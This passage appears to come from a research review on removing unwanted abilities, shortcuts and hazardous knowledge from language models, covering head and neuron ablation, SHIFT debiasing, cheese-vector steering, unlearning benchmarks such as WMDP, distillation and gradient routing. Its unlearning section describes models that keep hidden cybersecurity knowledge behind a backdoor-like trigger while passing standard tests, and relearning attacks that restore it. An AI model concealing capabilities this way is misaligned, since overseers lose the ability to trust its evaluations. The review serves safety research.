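Other studies suppress recitation by changing different parts of a model. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), removing about 61 per cent of the attention heads in GPT-2 XL cut the number of memorised sequences it reproduced from 5,590 to 315. Perplexity improved from 10.08 to 9.16, though on the same benchmark used to choose the heads. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, ablated memorisation in the Pythia models by changing a small set of influential weights, and found that the lower layers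 were most involved. If recitation needs many parts to work together, disrupting any of them may stop it. Stopping recitation by changing one part is therefore weak evidence that the text was stored there.

### Pruning a model down to one skill

An engineer can also start from what should remain. Michaud and colleagues, who tried to reduce Llama-3.2-1B to a model for Python code, score each group of weights *g*, such as those of one neuron, by how much its removal changes the loss on the wanted skill:

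*s*(*g*) = | average loss without *g* − average loss with *g* |

They then delete the groups with the lowest scores. Testing every neuron in a language model this way takes too long, so they estimate the score from the slope of the loss:

estimated *s*(*g*) = | Σ *θ*ᵢ × ∂*L*/∂*θ*ᵢ |

The sum runs over the weights *θ*ᵢ in the group, and ∂*L*/∂*θ*ᵢ is how steeply the loss *L* changes with each one. This estimate ignores curvature. If the loss is at a sharp minimum with respect to a neuron's weights, every slope is zero and so is the estimated score, although deleting the neuron would raise the loss sharply. In Llama-3.2-1B, the estimates matched the true scores only moderately well, which may partly explain why deleting the lowest-scoring neurons worked no better, after retraining, than deleting random ones.

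Skills can also be hard to separate because one is built from others. Michaud and colleagues tested this with a version of their odd-or-even task that covered 16 digits. When the training data also included four smaller tasks, each covering four of those digits, 27 of 40 networks learned the large task. Without the smaller tasks, none of the 40 learned it within 2 billion examples. A network probably solves the four small tasks first and then combines the results. If so, deleting the small skills because they seemed irrelevant would destroy the large one too.

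The researchers call this task fairly contrived, and note that a self-driving car doesn't need training on a broad collection of text. But where skills build on one another in this way, a developer may have to train a broad model first and cut it down afterwards. For Python, pruning Llama-3.2-1B and retraining it reached the same loss at the same size with less data than training a small model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model.

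### Smaller pieces of weight

Neurons and curvature directions may simply be the wrong units to delete. Parameter decomposition tries to learn better ones, by splitting each weight matrix into many simple pieces:

**W** = Σ **U**_c **V**_cᵀ + **Δ**

Piece *c* reads the direction **V**_c and writes the direction **U**_c, and **Δ** is whatever the pieces leave out. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained such pieces for a small language model with 67 million weights. The training favours decompositions in which each token needs only a few pieces. It also searches for the most damaging ways to remove the supposedly unneeded pieces, and adjusts the decomposition so that those removals do less harm. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average token needed 205 of them.

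Some of these pieces have narrow roles. After "< u , v", the model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 54.7 per cent. Removing one piece lowered this to 15.8 per cent, removing another lowered it to 24.3 per cent, and removing both lowered it to 4.6 per cent. The model then favoured other closing marks, such as a round bracket, so it still predicted a closing mark but no longer the right type. Removing these pieces is more selective than deleting a whole layer or head, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not measure how the removal affected other text.

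The researchers did measure side effects when they rewrote one piece to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. A conventional method, which trained a small addition to the weights on 947 examples, made the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers say they cherry-picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a small number of pieces that dealt only with them. The pieces are also less independent than the training was meant to make them. A 160-step search found combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal completely changed the model's output.

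Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) test deletion more directly in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. Their version of decomposition covers only the weights involved in chosen inputs, but it also trains on ordinary text so that the pieces interfere with that text as little as possible. In a 12-layer model, they targeted two conventional Python completions, "np" after "import numpy as" and "pd" after "import pandas as". They found pieces specific to each completion, and deleting those pieces removed it while leaving predictions on other text almost unchanged. When they left ordinary text out of the training, every piece they found had heavy side effects.

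A broader ability was harder to isolate. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues had studied, Vigouroux and Sharkey found 1,638 pieces involved in CSS, a language for styling web pages. They could not delete them all, because many were also used for other kinds of text. Some were specific enough to remove safely, such as one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Deleting that piece made predictions worse on CSS without affecting other languages, but it did not come close to removing the model's knowledge of CSS.

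The method may also miss backup mechanisms, because it looks for the fewest pieces that reproduce the model's output. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number in two independent ways, and the decomposition missed many of the parts involved. They found preliminary signs of the same problem for CSS, but not for the two Python completions.

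## Removing unwanted shortcuts

Deleting memorised text succeeds if the model stops reciting it. Removing a shortcut should also make the model more accurate on inputs where the shortcut misled it, but only if the shortcut competed with a sound mechanism in the model, rather than being part of what gives the model its ability.

Most experiments of this kind use classifiers. Researchers train a classifier on data in which a misleading cue always or nearly always accompanies the right answer, try to remove the classifier's reliance on the cue, and test it on data in which the cue no longer reliably accompanies the right answer.

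### A classifier that relied on gender

Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced SHIFT, one of the most direct tests of the removal proposal, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, as it processed short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier that recognised only gender would have made no mistakes in training. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

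The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split the model's activity into learned features, and estimated how much the classifier relied on each one. This gave a circuit of 67 features. They then read the passages that activated each feature most strongly and looked at the words it promoted, to judge whether it was related to a person's profession. They decided that 55 were not, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. They set these 55 to zero, and in an optional last step retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies. They never needed a labelled biography of a male nurse or a female professor.

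| Version of the classifier | Profession right (per cent) | Agrees with gender (per cent) | Profession right in the worst group (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features off, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons off instead | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about half the time. The worst group is the one that the classifier classifies least accurately among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

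Gender gives the right answer for male professors and female nurses, and the first two columns together imply that the original classifier got about 99 per cent of them right. It got about 25 per cent of female professors and male nurses right. After the ablation, the two figures were about 93 and 85 per cent. The gender features had therefore hurt accuracy more than they helped it, since removing them raised accuracy by 60 points where gender was misleading and lowered it by about 7 where gender was helpful. Retraining recovered some of that loss.

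Marks and colleagues also planned to judge neurons by hand, but they could interpret almost none of them. They instead used the balanced data to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to recognising gender. This worked much less well than SHIFT, even though it used labels that SHIFT did not. However, the comparison may understate how well neurons can work, because it included coordinates of layer outputs, which Arora and colleagues consider the wrong place to measure neurons.

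### Deleting the words instead

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a forum post, reports a similar result from a much simpler method that needs no autoencoders or inspection of features. The critics deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained an ordinary classifier on what was left. The classifier got 93.7 per cent of professions right, and 89.2 per cent in the worst group.

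That classifier read the first layer of Pythia-70M. When the critics used the fourth layer, as Marks and colleagues had, deleting the words gave only 86.5 per cent, which was worse than SHIFT with retraining. But anyone who only wanted an accurate classifier could use the first layer and would not need SHIFT.

The critics also found which of the 55 features mattered. Ten belong to the embedding, where the model represents each token before considering context. Switching off only those ten raised accuracy to 85.6 per cent, with 72.3 per cent in the worst group. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84 per cent, but just 58.5 per cent in the worst group. Much of SHIFT's success therefore came from removing information about individual words.

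A shortcut that someone can remove with a list of words is about as separate from the rest of a task as a shortcut can be. The experiment shows that deleting a competing cue can work, but not that it would work for a cue the model infers from the meaning of a whole passage. A reply under the post accepts most of the criticism and adds that SHIFT might fail wherever deleting words would fail. It also notes that SHIFT can reveal a shortcut nobody had noticed, whereas people can delete the words for a cue only if they already know about it.

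The critics say later studies got promising results on more complex data, but still in fairly artificial settings. They would like to see tests on reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. A reward model might favour answers that flatter the user over answers that are correct. Flattery has no fixed vocabulary, so a list of words would probably not remove it.

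### Whether the cue and the task share a direction

Not every shortcut a model can detect does much harm, so it would help to know in advance which ones are worth treating. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes a test based on directions in the running state. A simple linear classifier finds the direction **w**_c that best indicates the right answer, and another finds the direction **w**_s that best indicates the shortcut. Their entanglement is

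entanglement = |**w**_c · **w**_s| / (‖**w**_c‖ ‖**w**_s‖)

This is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 1 if they lie along the same line.

Singh trained two language models with about a billion weights each, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on three tasks with a misleading cue. In the first, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, and nearly all the negative training sentences were in capitals and the positive ones in lower case. In the second, the cue was a prefix, "Speaker 1:" or "Speaker 2:". In the third, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the cue was how many words the two shared. Singh then repeated the training with a penalty for aligning the two directions. The table shows results from training in which the cue matched the answer in 99 per cent of examples. Accuracy was measured on test data where the cue was absent or no longer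 indicated the answer.

| Cue | Model | Ordinary training (per cent) | With the penalty (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6 | 79.6 |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| Shared words | Llama | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Shared words | Gemma | 81.3 | 91.3 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0 | 85.8 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2 | 88.0 |

After ordinary training, entanglement for capitals was 0.28 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma, but for the prefix it was below 0.01 in both. Singh concludes that mitigation is worthwhile when the directions overlap. If they don't, the model can detect the cue without relying on it much.

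These results need replication. All four gains are exactly 10.0 points and both losses are exactly 0.2, which would be unlikely in six separate measurements. Singh's charts of entanglement during training also fit the conclusion poorly. In Llama's deeper layers, the values for the prefix and for shared words cover almost the same range, up to about 0.15, yet the penalty helped with only one of the two.

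The penalty also changes how a model learns, rather than deleting something it has already learned. Entanglement makes deletion more harmful, because removing the shortcut's direction also removes part of the task's direction. The overlap here is small, though. With an entanglement of 0.28, the task's direction would keep about 96 per cent of its length. If one direction captured the whole shortcut, deleting it should therefore do little harm, but Singh did not test this.

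### One shortcut in place of another

A model that loses one shortcut may turn to another. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested this with BERT, a small, early language model. They built six tasks, three with numbers and three with sentences, and planted two cues in each. They applied standard debiasing methods to the first cue and treated the second as unknown to the engineer. One method, reweighting, gives less weight in training to examples whose labels the known cue predicts well.

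The table shows how reweighting affected four of the tasks. Reliance is how often the model's answer agrees with a cue, so 0.5 means the cue has no influence and 1 means the model always follows it. The researchers measured accuracy on examples without either cue.

| Task | Reliance on known cue | Reliance on hidden cue | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.59 | 94.5 → 94.0 |
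| Compare two sums | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.90 | 83.0 → 80.1 |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6 → 67.1 |
| Work out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.92 → 0.47 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2 → 51.1 |

Reweighting eliminated the model's reliance on the known cue every time, so an engineer who tested only for that cue would have called it a success. But the model relied more on the hidden cue, and its accuracy hardly changed. It switched to the hidden cue least on the easiest task, comparing two numbers, where it already had a good method.

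In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues left out the hidden cue, so BERT had no other planted shortcut to adopt. Reweighting now raised its accuracy at comparing two numbers from 87 to 96 per cent, but BERT still did little better than chance with pronouns. The cue had been competing with a sound mechanism for comparing numbers, whereas BERT had no sound mechanism for pronouns. BERT is tiny by current standards, so its failure with pronouns is weak evidence of what current models can do.

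Li and colleagues found a similar problem in image models the same year. When they reduced a model's reliance on one shortcut, others did more damage, which they called the Whac-a-Mole effect (described in Alavi, 2026, *Peel, Don't Whack*). One of their tests used pictures of cars, with the background and a nearby object as the two shortcuts.

Alavi shows mathematically that this can happen even if the model doesn't rely on the remaining shortcut any more than before. In a simple linear model, the sound evidence and each shortcut add to or subtract from the score of the right answer. Suppose the car itself adds 1.0, a misleading background subtracts 1.5 and a helpful nearby object adds 1.0 (the numbers are invented). The score is 0.5, and the model is right. Removing the object shortcut lowers the score to −0.5, and the model is wrong, because the background still subtracts 1.5 and the object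 no longer offsets it.

In the worst case, when both shortcuts mislead, the same removal still raises the score from −1.5 to −0.5, and removing the background shortcut as well raises it to 1.0. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy in the worst group, and that an engineer can stop once the sound evidence outweighs all the remaining shortcuts together. Neural networks trained to tell cats from dogs, with four artificial shortcuts added to the pictures, followed the same pattern.

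This explanation also applies to deletion, because an ablated shortcut contributes nothing while the others stay the same. Depending on the background, the object may compete with it in one picture and combine with it in another. A loss of accuracy on some inputs therefore doesn't prove that the deletion was a mistake. In Ravichander and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training increased the model's reliance on the hidden cue, so retraining after a deletion could create a problem that the deletion alone would not.

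It is less clear how much removing one shortcut increases current language models' reliance on others. Two surveys, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) and *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), warn that this can happen. The second, which covers shortcuts that language models pick up from prompts, lists how shortcuts affect one another as a question for future research. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce several shortcuts at once in transformers, also says it is unknown how they interact.

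### An agent that looks for cheese

The experiments so far remove cues that help a model choose a label, but inner misalignment is a worry about goals. The closest test of removing a goal used a network that steers a mouse through mazes. During training, the mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right corner region. When researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Hubinger and colleagues imagined a similar agent, which learned to seek red things instead of doors.

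Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried to switch off the cheese-seeking without retraining. They ran the network on the starting position of a maze with and without the cheese, and recorded 32,768 activations about halfway through. The difference between the two sets is the "cheese vector":

cheese vector = activity with cheese − activity without cheese

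They then subtracted the same vector at every step of the mouse's path. At the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the median probability of turning towards the cheese across 100 mazes fell from 81 to 3 per cent.

The mouse could still find its way, but it usually headed for the top-right region instead of the cheese. It was about as unlikely as before to stand still or turn back at the fork. Adding random numbers of similar size made its movements incoherent, according to the team's earlier post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. The network therefore seems to find routes by a process that doesn't depend on the cheese.

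However, the experiment removed the intended behaviour, seeking cheese, whereas an engineer would want to remove the habit of going to the corner. Mini and colleagues also built a vector for the corner by comparing a maze in which the mouse could reach the extreme top-right square with the original maze. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but to their surprise, subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there.

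Subtracting the cheese vector may not have removed a goal at all. In many mazes, the mouse then behaved just as it did when there was no cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. Mini and colleagues conclude that the subtraction probably stops the network from perceiving cheese at that location. If so, the mouse may still go for cheese that appears somewhere else.

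Readers of the post raised the same question about another experiment. The team had found 11 channels (groups of activations laid out like a map of the maze) that track the cheese. The researchers could often send the mouse to a chosen square by raising a single activation in one of these channels. One reader asked why they called the channels part of the network's motivation, when they might only represent a belief about where the cheese is. Someone from the team's side replied that a motivation is just a circuit that draws the mouse towards a target, so changing the target changes the motivation. That definition works for steering the mouse, but an engineer who wants to delete a goal needs to know whether the circuit would still draw the mouse towards other targets.

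The network has only 3.5 million weights, but it also represented the goal redundantly. Changing all 11 channels together steered the mouse only slightly better than changing one. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also encode its location.

### Strengthening the reliable parts

An engineer can also leave the faulty parts of a model in place and strengthen the ones that work. *Failure by Interference* tests this on seven models, from GPT-2 small to CodeLlama-7b. The models had to finish lines of code such as "print(str(str(123" with the right number of closing brackets, from one to four. All of them could close one or two brackets, but most did badly with three or four, and every GPT-2 model failed completely with four.

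The researchers measured how well each attention head and neuron predicted the right number of brackets by itself. Most of the useful ones were reliable for only one of the four cases. In CodeLlama-7b, however, a single head was right almost every time in all four, more often than the whole model, which averaged 96 per cent. Other parts of the model sometimes outweighed that head's correct prediction.

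The method, called RASteer, ranks attention heads by how many of the four cases they handle well, and then by how reliably they promote the right token. It multiplies the output of the top heads by a fixed number between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy on the three- and four-bracket cases from 0 to about 100 per cent. Strengthening neurons instead had little or no effect, especially in the smaller models.

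Strengthening a sound head can be safer than deleting a faulty one. Suppose a model should close four brackets. A sound head adds 2 to the score for closing four, but a faulty head always adds 3 to the score for closing three, so the model closes three. Doubling the sound head's output raises its contribution to 4, and the model closes four. Deleting the faulty head would also correct this answer, but that head may be necessary when three is right and the sound head is weak.

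Side effects on general coding were small when the researchers strengthened 20 heads. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Before (per cent) | After (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 30.5 | 29.9 |
| Llama2-7b | 11.6 | 17.1 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 10.4 | 11.0 |

The changes in CodeLlama and Pythia amount to one problem each. With up to 60 heads, both models lost between 1 and 1.5 points.

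Accuracy depends heavily on which heads are strengthened. GPT-2 Medium reached about 100 per cent with ten strengthened heads, but accuracy fell to 4 per cent when the researchers also strengthened five heads that contribute to the task only at earlier positions in the text. These heads pass information to later parts of the network, which may not work properly when the signal is stronger than usual. In GPT-2 small, the method failed with four brackets, and the researchers could not find out why.

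The method also improved arithmetic, but by less. With 30 heads strengthened, Pythia-6.9b's multiplication accuracy rose from 14.4 to 34.7 per cent, and Llama3-8B's from 74.1 to 80.1 per cent. Llama3-8B's addition accuracy rose by only two points. GPT-2 XL still got every addition and subtraction problem wrong, presumably because it had no sound mechanism to strengthen.

These gains don't prove that the other parts were promoting wrong answers, because strengthening a correct signal would also help if that signal were too weak. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to turn off the supposedly faulty parts and see whether accuracy rose, but they did not report doing so. Nikankin and colleagues' analysis of wrong sums in Llama3-8B pointed to a weak correct signal.

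Reweighting also can't replace deletion when the aim is to remove a rule, because the faulty parts are still there. The stronger heads outweigh them only on inputs where those heads respond correctly. The bracket tests used prompts built from the same templates as the examples the researchers used to choose the heads, so they don't show whether the stronger heads would still outweigh the faulty parts on unfamiliar code.

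## Removing hazardous knowledge after training or keeping it out

Strengthening a model's sound parts does not help a developer who wants the model to lack an ability. The concern is usually knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer system. Removing a misleading shortcut can improve a model because the shortcut gives wrong answers. Hazardous knowledge is correct, and virologists and security engineers need much of it for their work, so removing it makes the model safer but less capable.

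Developers can try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model after training, which researchers call unlearning. They can also leave the hazardous text out of the training data, or train the model so that what it learns from that text is confined to weights they can delete later.

### How researchers score unlearning

The usual test comes from *The WMDP Benchmark*, a 2024 paper with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions are a proxy for dangerous expertise, covering harmless facts that a person with that expertise would probably know. Each biology question has four options, so guessing gets about 25 per cent right. Unlearning should lower accuracy on the target questions, called the forget score, to about that level. The retain score is accuracy on everything the model should still be able to do.

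A developer could get both scores right without removing any knowledge, by training the model to pick an option at random whenever a question mentions viruses. Researchers therefore also measure relearning, by training the unlearned model a little further on the target material and testing it again. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) do this at several learning rates and use the result from the rate that restores the most performance. They give the same extra training to an "oracle", a model trained from scratch without the target material. The oracle also learns something from this training, so relearning is a sign of hidden knowledge only if the unlearned model learns faster than the oracle.

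In 2024, Deeb and Roger proposed a stricter test. They retrain the model on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to remove, then ask it about others that can't be guessed from those. One of their datasets, described in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, pairs random names with random years of birth. If retraining on some of the years brings back the others, the weights must still have contained them.

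### Changing outputs, activity or weights

Most methods train the model on two collections of text, a forget set and a retain set. Gradient difference works on the outputs. It minimises

*L* = −*L*(forget) + *L*(retain)

where each term on the right is the model's loss on that set. The minus sign turns ordinary training around, so the model gets worse at predicting the forget set while it stays good at predicting the retain set. MaxEnt, a gentler method, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the forget set.

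Other methods change the model's activations. The WMDP paper introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which pushes the activations at certain layers in a random direction on forget text and keeps them close to their original values on retain text. Circuit breaking trains small additions to the weights so that the activations on harmful text become perpendicular to the original ones.

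A third family of methods edits the weights that seem to store the knowledge, the approach closest to deleting neurons in the arithmetic studies. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that splits a model's parameters into simpler parts, edits the parts that encode a concept such as Harry Potter, and reassembles the parameters.

Lee and colleagues compared methods on a small model they had trained partly on arithmetic. The model was supposed to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, so the retain score measures how well it kept harmless knowledge very close to what it was supposed to lose.

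| Method | Multiplication and division (per cent right) | Addition and subtraction (per cent right) |
|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt | 1.3 | 80 |
| RMU | 6.8 | 62 |

RMU did worse on both scores. The researchers tried many settings for each method and kept the one with the best balance, so each row is one point on a trade-off curve. Nikankin and colleagues found that arithmetic operations share many neurons, so some loss of addition is unsurprising. But this overlap alone can't explain the 18-point difference between the methods, since both started from the same model.

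After a little more training on multiplication and division, models unlearned with either method regained the ability much faster than an oracle could learn it. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) argues that methods based only on ordinary gradient training deactivate unwanted abilities rather than remove them.

### Knowledge that stayed in 14 of 23 models

In the second part of their work on neurons, published in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined the internals of 23 public models that had undergone unlearning. They used the 1,987 cybersecurity questions from WMDP, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026). Accuracy on the standard test had fallen towards chance while general performance held up, so unlearning appeared successful on both the forget and retain scores.

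Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the possible answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had got right. A model without the knowledge should rank the right answer first about a quarter of the time, or somewhat more if the wording gives clues.

Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons before and after unlearning. In the models that did best on the standard test, certain neurons had become 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity but stayed weakly active on other text. This activity adds noise that disrupts how the model calculates its answer but leaves the knowledge in place. They liken this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, because text about cybersecurity triggers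 the model's failure.

In some models, a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons accounted for part of the lost accuracy, as Inc. Russia reports, while neurons chosen at random accounted for almost none. A 2024 research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, had already given a similar explanation of RMU. It found that RMU mostly fills the running state with junk in hazardous contexts and leaves the model largely intact underneath.

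Some methods seem to work differently, including gradient ascent, its relatives NPO and SimNPO, and TAR, which trains a model against simulated attempts at relearning. After these methods are applied, models appear to compute the answer in the middle layers and suppress it near the last layer. The damage also spread to text unrelated to cybersecurity.

In the backdoor cases, unlearning seems to have added a heuristic that detects a pattern in the input (this text is about cybersecurity) and spoils the output, whatever the question is. Training can add such a rule much more easily than it can selectively remove thousands of facts, and a model with the rule does well on both standard scores. Shone and Dunlap suspect that a method that actually erased the information might do worse on current tests, because the knowledge may be connected with other topics. Their audit of single neurons gives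 some reason to expect this, since it found facts spread over neurons that represent related concepts.

The count of 14 is based on how models ranked answers to multiple-choice questions. Shone and Dunlap did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack. The other nine models may still have the knowledge even though the ranking did not reveal it. The results apply only to the models and methods in the study, so they do not prove that unlearning can never work. However, Shone and Dunlap think a trained model may be unable to forget cybersecurity knowledge completely if the facts are missing from the list of material to remove. They suggest separating hazardous information during training instead.

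### Two models with the same outputs

An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows why testing a model's outputs can't settle whether knowledge is gone. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and an oracle model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs were practically indistinguishable. This is the best result that any method based on outputs could achieve.

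When the bilingual model and the oracle were both trained on Korean, the bilingual model recovered it far faster than the oracle learned it. A network that started from random weights and was trained to copy the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Two models can therefore give nearly the same outputs even though only one of them still has knowledge of Korean.

Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs, and companies already use it to make cheaper versions of large models. Lee and colleagues unlearned a model by one of the ordinary methods, then distilled it into a network with random weights. The new network learns only from the old model's outputs, so knowledge that the old model holds but no longer expresses mostly isn't transferred. In some cases the new network resisted relearning almost as well as an oracle, a model never trained on the unwanted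 knowledge.

A full distillation is expensive because it trains a new network from scratch. A cheaper variant, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it, and then repairs it by distillation:

**θ**(damaged) = (1 − *α*) **θ**(unlearned) + *αβ***N**

Here **θ** stands for all the weights, **N** is random noise, *β* sets the size of the noise, and *α* sets how much of the old weights is replaced with noise, from none at *α* = 0 to all at *α* = 1. A larger *α* makes the removal more durable, but the repair takes more compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute and labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

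Distillation takes much less compute than retraining but far more than deleting some neurons. It also can't restore what the unlearning damaged. Lee and colleagues got weaker results in arithmetic when they started from RMU, which they attribute to RMU's poorer balance between the two scores. Their experiments on language and arithmetic used small models, and about half the training data in the language experiment was in the language to be removed. They also report better resistance on WMDP.

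### Leaving the text out

If a model is never trained on text about a subject, it has no knowledge of that subject to suppress later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which text related to biological threats had been removed. That text was hard to find among hundreds of millions of documents. They first had a language model extract technical terms from 24,453 relevant papers, then searched every training document for those terms. About 92 per cent of the documents contained too few of them to need further checking. In the fuller version of the filter, a small classifier then checked the rest, using an estimated 0.83 per cent of the compute used for training.

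The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training data. O'Brien and colleagues still saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training could withstand. Earlier researchers had usually undone such methods within a few hundred steps.

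The unfiltered model answered only about 50 per cent of the WMDP biology questions correctly, so filtering could lower its score by only about 25 points before it reached chance. A stronger unfiltered model would probably score higher, and a stronger filtered model might also infer more of the missing knowledge from the text that remained.

Filtered models lacked dangerous facts but could still read and reason about them when they appeared in the prompt, for example because a search tool had found them. Similarly, when Merullo and colleagues deleted the weights behind memorised text, the deletion harmed answers from memory much more than answers from a supplied source. Circuit breaking helped against information in the prompt, but none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood further training combined with information in the prompt.

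Filters also discard a good deal of harmless text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out that the hazardous-biology filter from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 per cent of its targets, but that only 44 per cent of what it flags is hazardous. A looser filter would keep more harmless documents, but also more hazardous ones. Larger models learn more from each example, so a few missed documents could matter more as models grow.

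### Storing the knowledge where developers can delete it

Gradient routing avoids some of this problem by training on everything but controlling which weights learn from which text. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tested it on a model with 0.7 billion weights. Whenever training reached one of 20 words or word fragments related to virology, the changes went to 80 chosen neurons in each of the first eight layers. The researchers later deleted those neurons and retrained the model on some virology text to see whether the knowledge returned. The loss was still 0.182 higher than before on biology text from WMDP (a rise of about 20 per cent in perplexity), but only 0.032 higher on general text (about 3 per cent). Labelling 20 words or fragments was therefore enough to collect knowledge about the wider subject in the chosen neurons.

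Shilov and colleagues, in a project by Anthropic fellows and staff, developed a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in every layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology changed only these parts. The researchers turned the biology parts off for a tenth of the other articles, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network. After training, the researchers set the biology parts to zero.

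They compared this with two filters. The weak filter left out articles labelled as biology, and the strict one also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows how much biology text each model had to be trained on before it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia.

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 13 |
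| Weak filter | 85 |
| Strict filter | 92 |
| SGTM | 92 |

About 137 million of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or 3.7 per cent, were biology text. To relearn biology, the SGTM model needed two thirds as much biology text as the original training had contained, and the RMU model needed less than a tenth. The SGTM model may resist relearning partly because it is slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model that was equally good at general text, the two ended up relearning at about the same rate.

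Every approach made the model worse at subjects related to biology. Even the weak filter, which kept all the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, made the model worse at predicting them, because knowing biology helps with those subjects. The strict filter did the most damage, and SGTM fell between the two filters while removing more biology knowledge than either. On general topics, SGTM's effect was equivalent to training with 5 to 6 per cent less compute.

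SGTM's main advantage appears when labels are missing. In a smaller experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish parts, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million Spanish tokens. Once some neurons specialise in Spanish, further Spanish text mostly changes those neurons, whether or not it is labelled, an effect known in the gradient routing literature as absorption. If absorption also occurs in large models, developers can encourage a capability to become separable, although they can't count on finding it separable in a model trained the ordinary way.

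### Modules for several subjects

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach so that one model can serve users with different permissions. Their method, GRAM, came out of a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic. It gives every MLP layer a large core and several small modules, one per subject:

layer output = core(**h**) + *m*₁**E**₁(**h**) + *m*₂**E**₂(**h**) + …

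Here **h** is the layer's input, **E**₁ and **E**₂ are modules, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Training on virology text always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. A vetted laboratory could then use the model with that module on, while everyone else could use it with the module off. One training run with four modules allows 16 on/off combinations.

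Roland and colleagues measure what a model has lost with a compute ratio. If a model with its virology module off predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did after 6,000 of its 10,000 training steps, its compute ratio for virology is 0.6. In a first test with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was supposed to keep, and separately trained filtered models scored 0.96. On one removed topic, stories about a deadline, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered model 0.65. The filtered model scored well above zero even though it had never seen those stories, presumably because predicting them mostly requires knowing ordinary English.

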